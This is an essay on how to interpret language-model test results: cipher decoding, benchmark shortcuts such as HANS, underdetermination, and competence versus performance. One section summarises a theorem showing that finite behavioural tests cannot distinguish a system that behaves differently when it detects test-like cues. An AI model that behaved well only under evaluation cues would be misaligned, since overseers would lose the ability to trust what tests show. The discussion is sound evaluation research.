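The errors were very different when the models could barely decode a cipher. Turning GPT-4's reply into the correct answer took an average of 3.4 single-character changes for rot-13, which is a fairly minor misreading, and 68.4 for rot-10. Many of the rot-10 replies had nothing to do with the message. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor who had won awards for journalism as "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of Hamlet's speech. It decoded another message as a version of the sentence about a quick brown fox.

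The Bayesian argument predicts this for a model that gets almost no information from the cipher. The near-zero score for rot-10 could not have shown this, because a model that replied with random letters would have scored the same.

Some errors fell between these extremes. GPT-4 decoded the rot-2 version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". Four of the eight words are right, and "cake" has the same length and the same first and last letters as "come". GPT-4 seems to have used part of the encoded message and filled in the rest with likely English.

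Other errors fit the argument less well. In rot-2, "This decision was influenced by the political climate" became "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so a general preference for common text can't explain the mistake. The researchers suggest that because the prompt was about ciphers, it made cipher-related words more likely in the reply. A system trained to continue text could still plausibly make this mistake, but it comes from the probability of the answer given the instructions rather than its probability regardless of the question.

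People might make some of these mistakes too. The preprint cites experiments in which people read implausible sentences as more sensible ones, and it predicts that human decoders would sometimes write "own" for "owl". The study didn't test any people, so its results can't show that this kind of error is unique to language models.

GPT-4 also gave no useful warning that it was likely to be wrong. In a small check through the chat website, the researchers collected 15 wrong answers to questions about counting, article swapping and rot-10. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10, it rated every question 1.

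### Whether better prompts removed the effects

A model might do badly on a plain request because it has to answer without working through the steps first. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tried two other kinds of prompt on shift ciphers. One told the model to think step by step. The other, a chain-of-thought prompt, showed "Fgnl urer!" being decoded one letter at a time and told the model to decode the new message the same way.

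Both prompts substantially improved decoding but seemed to make encoding worse. The effect of output probability remained, and for GPT-4 it was highly significant with every kind of prompt. Accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13, and rot-1 and rot-3 were still easier than rot-2.

The result for task frequency was less clear than this suggests. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4's advantage on rot-13 over rot-2 in decoding was no longer significant (P = 0.22). The researchers point out that its advantage over rot-12 was still highly significant, but they had originally chosen rot-2 as the comparison, and a second comparison is weaker evidence when the first has failed. Perhaps counting back two places is easy once a model writes out every letter, but counting back 12 is not. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examines this kind of decoding in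 more detail, using GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave no correct answers on the keyboard cipher, even with a chain-of-thought prompt. Adding a diagram of the keyboard raised GPT-4's score to 1%, and a complete list of letter substitutions raised it to 12%. Yet its replies contained far fewer wrong letters than they would have if it could use only the substitutions in the worked example. This showed that GPT-4 had learned quite a lot about where the keys are, which scoring whole sentences had hidden.

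The researchers also tried few-shot prompting, which includes several questions and their correct answers in the prompt. Task frequency and the probability of the example still affected accuracy. In some cases, the models benefited more when the worked examples resembled the question they had to answer. The best remedy may have been to avoid decoding through text prediction. In informal tests, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs could do much better on the researchers' tasks when it used this feature.

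## The view that behaviour fits more than one task

The 2023 results show when GPT-4 answered correctly and what its wrong answers looked like. Inferring which task it was solving takes a further step, because the same answers may fit several hypotheses that can't all be true. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination.

It is hard to tell from a language model's behaviour which task it is solving, partly because any finite set of test results fits many different functions. Also, a reply is a mistake only relative to some task, so anyone who lists a model's mistakes has already assumed which task it should have been doing.

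### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a famous example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about what makes it true that someone means one thing rather than another by a word. Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

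x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Everything the person has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition. Doing more sums doesn't settle which function the person is using, because the sceptic can move the exception to larger numbers. Kripke considers a function that differs from addition only when the numbers are too large for the person to add in a lifetime.

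According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic claims that no fact about a person's behaviour or mind makes it true that they meant addition. He lets the person have a perfect memory and flawless arithmetic, and allows any such fact to be considered, so the puzzle is not meant to be about evidence.

Someone who tests a network has an easier problem, because the network's parameters determine how it will answer 68 + 57 and the evaluator can run it to find out. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a similar reply about people, that a person meant addition because they would have answered 125 if asked. Kripke's objections to such replies concern meaning. For a network, the only difficulty is that nobody can test every input.

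An evaluator who tries 100 of the 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word messages leaves 10⁴⁰ − 100 untried. Even if we record only whether each reply is right or wrong, 2^(10⁴⁰ − 100) different patterns of success and failure are consistent with the test results.

Most of those patterns are as far-fetched as quus, but GPT-4's results on shift ciphers were rather like quus. Someone who tested only shifts of 1, 3 and 13 might well have concluded that GPT-4 could shift letters by any number.

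### What counts as a mistake

Kripke also discusses a person who answers 6 + 5 with 10, 6 + 6 with 11 and 6 + 7 with 12. If we work out which function this person is computing from the answers alone, it is x + y − 1, and every answer is correct. Most of us would say that the person is adding and gives answers that are one too low, but we can call the answers mistakes only if we have already decided that the person is adding.

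GPT-4's error of writing "changed" instead of "chanted" can be interpreted in the same way. It is a failure if the task is to decode the text, but a success if the task is only to write a likely English sentence.

It is less clear that "changed" succeeds at next-word prediction, because a good predictor must take account of all the earlier text, including the coded message. On a web page that gives a rot-13 message followed by its solution, the next word would normally be the correct one, "chanted". "Changed" is therefore a poor prediction in that setting, even if it would be likely in ordinary English text.

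A language model's score measures only how well its replies match the request. It can't show whether the network has a decoding procedure that sometimes fails or some other procedure that is working as usual. If a person's replies didn't match the request, we could point this out and see whether they accept the correction.

### Four ways to decode a cipher

Comparing specific procedures shows which of these possibilities a test can rule out. Here are four that a network might have learned:

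- **Three tables.** It has exact letter tables for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and nothing for the others.
- **Shift rule.** It moves each letter back by the number in the prompt, but gets 1 letter in 100 wrong. It also leans towards likely English, as the Bayesian argument predicts.
- **Guessing.** It ignores the coded message and writes something plausible.
- **Twenty-five tables.** It has a separate letter table for every shift, with the same rate of slips and the same leaning towards likely English as the shift rule.

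As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a message has 80 letters, the model slips on 1% of them, and one wrong letter spoils the message. The predicted accuracy is then 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. In ordinary English, the model's leaning towards likely text will repair many of the slips. If it repairs nine out of ten, accuracy rises to 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%. In a strange message, it repairs few slips and sometimes replaces a correct word with a likelier one, so accuracy is 45% at best.

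| Procedure | Shifts 1, 3 and 13, probable answer | Shifts 1, 3 and 13, improbable answer | Other shifts, probable answer | Other shifts, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tables | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift rule | 92% | 45% or less | 92% | 45% or less |
| Guessing | About 0% | 0% | About 0% | 0% |
| Twenty-five tables | 92% | 45% or less | 92% | 45% or less |

Guessing might occasionally get a very famous sentence right. Otherwise it fails everywhere, because it has almost no chance of matching a whole message.

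| Pair | Test that separates them |
|---|---|
| Three tables and shift rule | Ordinary sentences at a rare shift, such as 12 |
| Three tables and twenty-five tables | The same |
| Three tables and guessing | Any sentences in rot-13 |
| Shift rule and guessing | Ordinary sentences at any shift |
| Twenty-five tables and guessing | The same |
| Shift rule and twenty-five tables | No accuracy test on these 25 ciphers |

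GPT-4's results don't fit any of the four. Exact tables can't explain why it did worse on rot-13 when the answers were improbable, and a rule that works equally well at every shift can't explain its failures at the rare ones. The results would fit a mixture of imperfect tables for the three common shifts, a bias towards likely English, and guessing at the other shifts. They would also fit a general rule that makes far more errors at rare shifts. If the number of errors can vary freely from shift to shift, the two descriptions predict the same scores.

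Wrong answers can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same score. At a shift of 12, a network with the three tables and a network that guesses would both score zero. But using the rot-13 table on a rot-12 message would put every letter one place too early in the alphabet, turning "Stay" into "Rszx", while guessing would produce fluent English. McCoy and colleagues got Shakespeare from GPT-4 at a shift of 10, which looks like guessing.

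However, the wrong answers can't show whether the model uses the shift rule or the 25 tables. Both algorithms compute the same function on all 25 ciphers, so even a complete set of test results would fit both. The tables contain only 650 letter pairs, which is very little for a large network to store. A researcher could try to distinguish the two with a different problem, such as a cipher that uses an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, and newer controlled tests make similar changes. Evidence from inside the network might also help. The difference has no practical consequences for a user who will only meet the 25 ordinary shifts.

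### A benchmark that a shortcut could pass

Researchers had met this problem in earlier networks that performed natural language inference. In this task, a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails (implies) the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a standard benchmark for the task, has 392,702 training examples and separate test examples.

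McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks could do well on MNLI by using shortcuts. They considered three:

- **Word overlap:** say "entailment" if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This wrongly implies that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- **Subsequence:** say "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
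- **Constituent:** say "entailment" if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The MNLI training set gives a reason to suspect these shortcuts in particular. It has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network could handle them by adding a rule about words like "not". Training therefore does little to make the network learn grammar for this purpose.

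To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. A shortcut gives the right answer on half the templates and the wrong answer on the other half. They chose words that kept the sentences plausible when the nouns were swapped, since a network might otherwise reject "The book read the student" merely because it is absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MNLI training set.

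They then trained four networks on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The fourth, BERT, was among the best systems for the task at the time and had already been trained to fill in hidden words in a large amount of text. Random guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Network | MNLI test set | HANS, where word overlap misleads | HANS, where subsequence misleads | HANS, where constituent misleads |
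|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four networks scored at least 93% where the shortcuts gave the right answer, but far below chance where the shortcuts gave the wrong one. The low scores are more informative than scores near 50% would have been, because a network answering at random would get about half the examples right. These networks consistently gave the answer that the shortcuts predict.

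HANS alone would not have established this, because a network that answered "entailment" to everything would produce much the same HANS results. The MNLI scores rule that out. Even together, the two sets of scores don't identify the shortcut exactly. Every hypothesis in HANS uses words from its premise, so a vaguer rule, such as saying "entailment" when two sentences look alike, would probably fail on the same examples. The researchers claim only that the behaviour is consistent with their three shortcuts.

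People don't fail in this way. Participants recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set and retrained the networks. BERT now scored 100% in every HANS category, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MNLI score was therefore barely different for a network that failed on HANS and one that succeeded.

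The perfect score also had more than one possible explanation, because BERT might simply have learned the 30 templates. To check, the researchers left some templates out of the extra training. When they left out sentences that swapped subject and object, BERT still scored 100% on them, up from 0% before the extra training. But when they left out passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, its score on those fell from 100% to 0%. The training set still contained passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

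### One hundred copies of the same network

The HANS results came from one trained copy of each network. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested whether other copies would behave the same way. They trained 100 copies of the same BERT, which had already learned from general text, on MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

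On MNLI, the 100 copies were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

On HANS, the copies gave fairly similar results in five of the six main categories. The exception was the category where word overlap misleads:

| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
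|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all examples where word overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Sentences with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |

One copy of a network trained on MNLI never distinguished between the meanings of sentences such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", while another did so about two times in three. Their benchmark scores were too similar to tell them apart. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on MNLI has many equally good solutions and that chance determines which one a network reaches.

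*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples and those that did badly had parameters in separate regions of low training error.

This is hard for the teleological approach to explain, because all 100 copies had the same goal, data and architecture, and therefore the same training problem. The balance of examples in MNLI does suggest that the copies would tend to say "entailment" too readily, and on average they did. But the approach can't predict whether a particular copy will score 0% or 66%.

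Both studies tested models that are now outdated. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept that many earlier models used misleading shortcuts, but argue that today's language models do not rely purely on them. They cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) on turning statements into questions. An earlier type of network had learned a rule based on word order from one dataset. Language models trained on the same dataset with a different objective learned the rule based on grammatical structure. This supports the idea that the training objective matters, and shows that the data alone did not determine which rule a network would learn.

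### A proof about finite tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the underdetermination problem as a theorem. The subject is alignment, meaning whether an AI system follows the goals and constraints its developers intended, but the reasoning applies to any property that is supposed to hold beyond the tests. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
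2. The hypotheses under consideration include systems whose behaviour can depend on cues that are correlated with being tested.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree about every tested interaction but disagree about some that the evaluator hasn't tested.

Therefore, no test based on those interactions can distinguish the two hypotheses. If both hypotheses give each reply the same probability at every step of every tested interaction, they give each complete transcript the same probability. Any score the evaluator calculates from the transcripts will then have the same distribution under both, however many times the tests are repeated.

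The conclusion is close to a restatement of the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility, and says that the problem arises when nothing else constrains what the system does outside the tests. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on whether such pairs of hypotheses are realistic for actual models.

The same test behaviour can fit more than one task if a system relies on cues in the test. A cue can be anything that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, and the system doesn't have to recognise that it is being tested. For instance, the 2023 rot-13 prompts named the shift and included a short example. A network that could decode only when a prompt had that form would get the same score as one that could decode however the user asked.

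Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let I be the amount of information (in natural units) that the system's input carries about whether it is in a test or in ordinary use, assuming that the two are equally likely. Let V be the total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings, which is 0 if the distributions of its actions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

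V ≤ √(2I).

If the input gives no information about the setting, I and V are both 0. This is a reason to draw test questions from ordinary use.

Even without identifying the function, we can then use random sampling to estimate how often the model fails. If a model correctly decodes 100 messages picked at random from those that users send, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3% of such messages. It may still fail users who send unusual messages. If one message in 1,000 is a strange sentence of a kind the model gets wrong, the sample has about a 90% chance of including none.

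### Choosing among hypotheses that fit

Someone who accepts all of this can still reply that it is normal in science. A finite set of observations of a planet fits infinitely many orbits, and astronomers choose one anyway. Scientists have reasons to prefer some of the hypotheses that fit, and one of the best is that a hypothesis predicted a surprising result before anyone had observed it.

Bayes' rule shows why this counts as evidence. To update the odds between two hypotheses, we multiply them by how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose one hypothesis is that GPT-4's errors are random slips in single letters. Each of the seven letters in "chanted" could turn into 25 others, so only one of the 175 possible slips gives "changed". Suppose the rival hypothesis is that GPT-4 leans towards likely English, and that under it half of the errors on this word would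 be "changed". Seeing "changed" then multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by almost 90. A second, independent error of the same kind would raise that factor to more than 7,000.

GPT-4 could have written "changed" because it slipped and copied the coded letter *g* without shifting it. But the same slip would turn "owl" into "owy", and GPT-4 wrote "own". McCoy and colleagues had predicted that the models would restore the likelier word. Their explanation covers all of these errors, which makes it much more credible than one that needs a different slip for every sentence.

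The shifts on which GPT-4 succeeded provide similar support, because they were the three most common in web text. There are 2,300 ways to choose three shifts out of 25, so if the successes had fallen on three shifts at random, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 2,300.

A test result can favour one hypothesis over another only if they made different predictions. The shift rule gives each reply the same probability as the twenty-five tables do, so no result changes the odds between them, though a successful prediction can raise our confidence in both.

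Scientists often appeal to simplicity to choose between such hypotheses. Verheggen reports James Shaw's argument that "plus" means addition because addition is the most regular way to continue the sums people have already done. Simplicity is a reasonable guide to what people mean, but a risky one for networks. The shifts at which GPT-4 succeeded, 1, 3 and 13, follow no regular pattern in the alphabet. In the MNLI experiments, the word-overlap rule was simpler than the grammatical knowledge the researchers hoped to find, so a preference for simplicity would have favoured the shortcut.

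A better guide is what a particular kind of network learns easily from its training data. The teleological approach is most useful against the sceptic here, because it gives researchers a reason to take some odd functions more seriously than others. For example, it is worth testing for a decoder that works only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but not for one that works only for 2, 7 and 19. But the hundred BERTs shared a training problem too, and researchers still had to test each one to find out what it had learned.

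## The view that test failures can hide what a model can do

A system can have a rule and still give the wrong answer, just as a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Psychologists describe such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. If GPT-4 has a general rule for shifting letters but something about the test keeps it from applying that rule, its low scores on rare ciphers are weak evidence about what it has learned.

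### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines usually neglect the distinction between performance and competence. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" and fail to follow sentences with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar, but they make slips and have limited working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin doesn't know the language.

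Psychologists change the test to distinguish a missing ability from an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, named Nim Chimpsky, to sign. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became more credible that he lacked the ability.

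Firestone draws three rules for fair comparison from research on image recognition:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it also made the cat look more like a dog to people.
- **Give people machine limits.** Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. People who had to choose from the network's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
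- **Fit the task to each.** Human accuracy falls abruptly when a fragment of a picture becomes too small, while a network's accuracy seemed to fall gradually. But the researchers had chosen the fragments to suit people. With fragments chosen to suit the network, its accuracy also fell abruptly.

Testing conditions don't explain every failure. Nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone could find no difference in testing conditions that would explain this, and concluded that the networks probably lacked the ability.

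The claim that some obstacle hides a model's competence can be tested if its defender names the obstacle, because others can then remove it and see whether accuracy rises. The claim becomes impossible to refute if the defender proposes a new obstacle after every failure.

### Test formats that hide an ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, removed obstacles of this kind. They use "task demand" to mean a difficulty that a test adds beyond the ability it is meant to measure. They tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. For each of four abilities, they gave every model a more demanding test and a less demanding one.

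| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the other options |
| Solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Predict it in reply to a question about what comes next | Predict it directly after the passage |
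| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

The models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference tended to shrink as models got larger. This relationship with size was significant for digit patterns (P = 0.009), word prediction (P = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (P = 0.046), but not for the puzzles. The Pythia models were an exception on some tasks, where the difference stayed fairly constant across sizes. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. It showed both abilities earlier on the less demanding tests.

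Some of these differences are better evidence of hidden ability than others. A model that guesses will be right half the time when choosing between two answers to a puzzle, but almost never when writing its own. The small models also slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but strongly preferred odd answers to both, which doesn't look much like reasoning. The grammar result is more convincing because both tests offer two options, so a model would score 50% on each by guessing.

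Hu and Frank counted a test as less demanding partly because it resembled the models' training. Models are trained to predict the word after a passage, and answering a question about that word is a different task. McCoy and colleagues' approach would therefore also lead us to expect some of these format effects. The two views differ over whether poor results on the unfamiliar format are evidence about the ability itself.

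Guidance can affect test results as much as format does. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute about nested grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received nothing to tell them what the task was. Andrew Lampinen made up for this by putting a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

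This reversed the conclusion about the models, although examples can teach a model something new as well as show what it could already do. A few examples could hardly have taught a model English grammar, but they could have taught it a pattern that works for these sentences. The same is true of the people's training, so the comparison is fair even if it doesn't show what either group knew beforehand.

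### Human standards for machines

Millière and Rathkopf think that fear of treating models as too human has produced the opposite bias. Researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without the competence being tested, but seldom that it has failed despite having that competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. They distinguish three things that can stop a model from meeting that standard.

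The first possible cause of failure is a task demand, as in Hu and Frank's experiments. The second is a limit on computation. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed if it can write out intermediate steps. A cap on reply length can also cause failures on long puzzles, and the software used to run a test can affect the score. The third is interference inside the network. Small networks trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used to add hours on a clock, can develop a general method and still give wrong answers because memorised sums interfere with it.

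A task demand can hinder one system more than another. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they do, so counting may hardly hinder them.

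Trouble with counting wouldn't explain why GPT-4 did far better on rot-3 than on rot-2, which takes less counting, even if one also used it to excuse GPT-4's failure on rot-12. Counting is arguably an extra demand in a test of analogy, but it is part of the task in a shift cipher, because the user asked the model to move each letter a given number of places.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one. They judge a method by whether it is general, so an unfamiliar algorithm that worked on new sums would count as competence at addition, while a table of memorised sums would not. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question whether benchmarks made for people are right for models.

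### What remains after the obstacle goes

A model's wrong answers sometimes show why it failed. In an n-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one n places earlier. An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's poor scores that its working memory was limited to about three items, much like people's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models also name the earlier letter, which revealed the letter they were using. Qwen 1.5 14B, one of the weaker models, named the right letter every time on 1-back. On 2-back it did so only 9% of the time, and almost all its answers would have been correct for 1-back.

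That is poor evidence of a memory limit, but it doesn't show that the model could do 2-back either. Qwen 1.5 14B received detailed instructions and a worked example. In a further experiment, it got immediate feedback on short practice sequences and still never gave two correct answers in a row. It really did fail to follow the task, even if that failure was mislabelled as a memory limit. The stronger Gemma 2 27B is a better example of failures hiding what a model can do. It started each sequence doing 2-back and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through, and feeding it 1-back errors made the drift worse.

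Results from newer models can still be interpreted either way. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of the two people at the ends of the line was in front. It then reworded some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and asked again. The rule for finding the answer is the same however long the line is. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs. Guessing would give about 50% and 25%, respectively.

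Over lines of 4 to 1,024 names, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original wording rose from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% with the most reasoning, so its score without reasoning had greatly understated what it could do. But at 2,048 names, even with the most reasoning, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the equivalent one, although it had not run out of space to answer.

Jiang and Zhai hold that competence requires reliable success on every version and length. This is stricter than Firestone's definition, since English speakers who get lost in long sentences would fail a similar test of English. The standard is useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, but a model that fails it may still have the rule. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their results can't distinguish failures of inference from failures to find the relevant statement. They also changed how they presented the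 problems at 2,048 names, so length may not be the only cause of the failures there.

### Word pieces and letters

The most obvious hidden demand in the cipher tasks is spelling, because models receive text as tokens rather than letters. McCoy and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave all five models a spelling test. They found that the models could reliably spell their tokens, and concluded that tasks involving letters were reasonable tests.

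Knowing how a word is spelled may not be enough to use the spelling in a cipher. In an invented example, a model reads "punagrq" as *pun*, *ag* and *rq*, and writes "chanted" as *ch* and *anted*. To write *ch*, it needs the first two letters of *pun*. To write *anted*, it needs the last letter of *pun* and all of *ag* and *rq*, and it has to shift all five letters before writing any of them. A model could spell each piece perfectly when asked and still make mistakes here, so the spelling test rules out ignorance of the letters but not difficulty in using them.

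This difficulty probably does not explain the main findings. GPT-4 decoded most rot-1 messages, so it could often convert pieces to letters and back. Reversing a list of words requires no spelling, yet GPT-4 did much worse at it when the answer was improbable. The probability effect also remained when the chain-of-thought prompt had the models decode one letter at a time, which should make the letters much easier to use.

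The acronym task is more vulnerable to this objection. McCoy and colleagues attribute GPT-4's near-total failure at joining the second letters of words to how rarely people do it. But a model that can spell a word from the beginning may still have trouble picking out the second letter without writing the first letter. A prompt that asked for each word's spelling before the acronym would help separate the two explanations.

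### When the same prompt is not an equal test

McCoy and colleagues' more general defence is that they test both sides of each comparison in the same way. A confusing prompt would be equally confusing for probable and improbable answers, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-4 did better on the probable ones.

An obstacle that affects both conditions equally can't explain a difference in the model's performance between them, and neither can one so severe that the model fails in both. The argument is weaker if an obstacle makes the model rely more on what is likely.

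The invented decoder from the previous section shows how that could happen. In its 80-letter messages, a bias towards likely English repaired nine in ten slips when the text was ordinary. Suppose a harder format causes more slips, at the same rate for both kinds of message.

| Slips per letter | Accuracy, ordinary message | Accuracy, strange message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 7 points |
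| 1% | 92% | 45% | 47 points |
| 2% | 85% | 20% | 65 points |

The decoder has the same rule and the same leaning in every row. Changing only the format increases the difference between ordinary and strange messages from 7 points to 65.

Emura and Sugawara (2026) found an interaction of roughly this kind in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They gave models plausible sentences and implausible ones such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", then asked yes-or-no questions about who did what. In a second condition, they scattered arithmetic among the words and told the models to ignore it. In a third, the models had to do the arithmetic too. They analysed only sentence types that a model had understood at least 80% of the time without arithmetic.

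Having to solve the arithmetic widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini in most sentence types, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% throughout. The other four models did worse when arithmetic was present, but having to solve it made them no worse. Emura and Sugawara varied the plausibility of the sentence that the model read, while the answer was always "yes" or "no", so the results aren't direct evidence about output probability. They do show that an added demand can hurt performance more on unlikely material, even when the instructions are the same.

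A demanding prompt format could also reduce accuracy more on rare tasks than on common ones. Hu and Frank found that such formats harm the weakest models most. If the same is true of different abilities within one model, a demanding format would reduce accuracy more on rot-12 than on rot-13. But this assumes that the model is already weaker at rot-12, which is much of what McCoy and colleagues set out to show.

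Their comparative claim therefore still holds. In the invented example, strange messages are harder in every row because the model favours likely English. But we can't infer from the size of the gap how well the model has learned the cipher. The Bayesian argument requires some uncertainty about the correct answer, which could come from either imperfect learning or an awkward format.

### The missing human baseline

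McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than language models, partly because human minds have to do many things besides predict words. They also expect people to be better at applying one abstract procedure to every shift, using working memory and explicit reasoning. But they acknowledge that they can't make strong claims without testing people in the same settings. Earlier research found that people, too, sometimes do better on a practised task than on a similar new one, and that they process likely sentences more easily.

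*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* complains more broadly that critics of AI rarely examine how researchers chose and scored the human performance used for comparison. It warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, few people have tried decoding a hundred sentences of rot-12, though it is easy to imagine a person doing it flawlessly.

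Emura and Sugawara tested people on a smaller version of their experiment. The accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points without arithmetic, 3.5 with arithmetic that people could ignore, and 6.4 when they had to solve it. GPT-4o showed the same trend, but the analysis of the human results kept only 14 of the 33 participants, too few for a significance test.

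To run the cipher study on people, researchers would have to decide which conditions match GPT-4's. With a pencil and a written alphabet, people could work through each letter separately, which GPT-4 could not do when it had to answer immediately. Without these aids, people would have to hold the message in memory and might start guessing words from the first few letters. Researchers could test people both ways, using common and rare shifts and ordinary and strange sentences, to see whether people who can't write anything down show gaps in accuracy similar to GPT-4's. If they did, GPT-4's gaps would be weaker evidence of a difference between models and people, but still good evidence about which messages GPT-4 is likely to get wrong.

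## Whether a network solves the problem it was trained on

GPT-4's errors lean towards probable text, and McCoy and colleagues attribute this to its training. In one experiment in *Embers of Autoregression*, they asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. It got 46% right when the numbers were in digits, 39% in lower-case words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 is primarily a language model, not a mathematical one. But a system that multiplied properly and had trouble reading odd spellings could produce the same scores.

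People often run together three claims about such results:

- Training on next-word prediction caused the probability effects.
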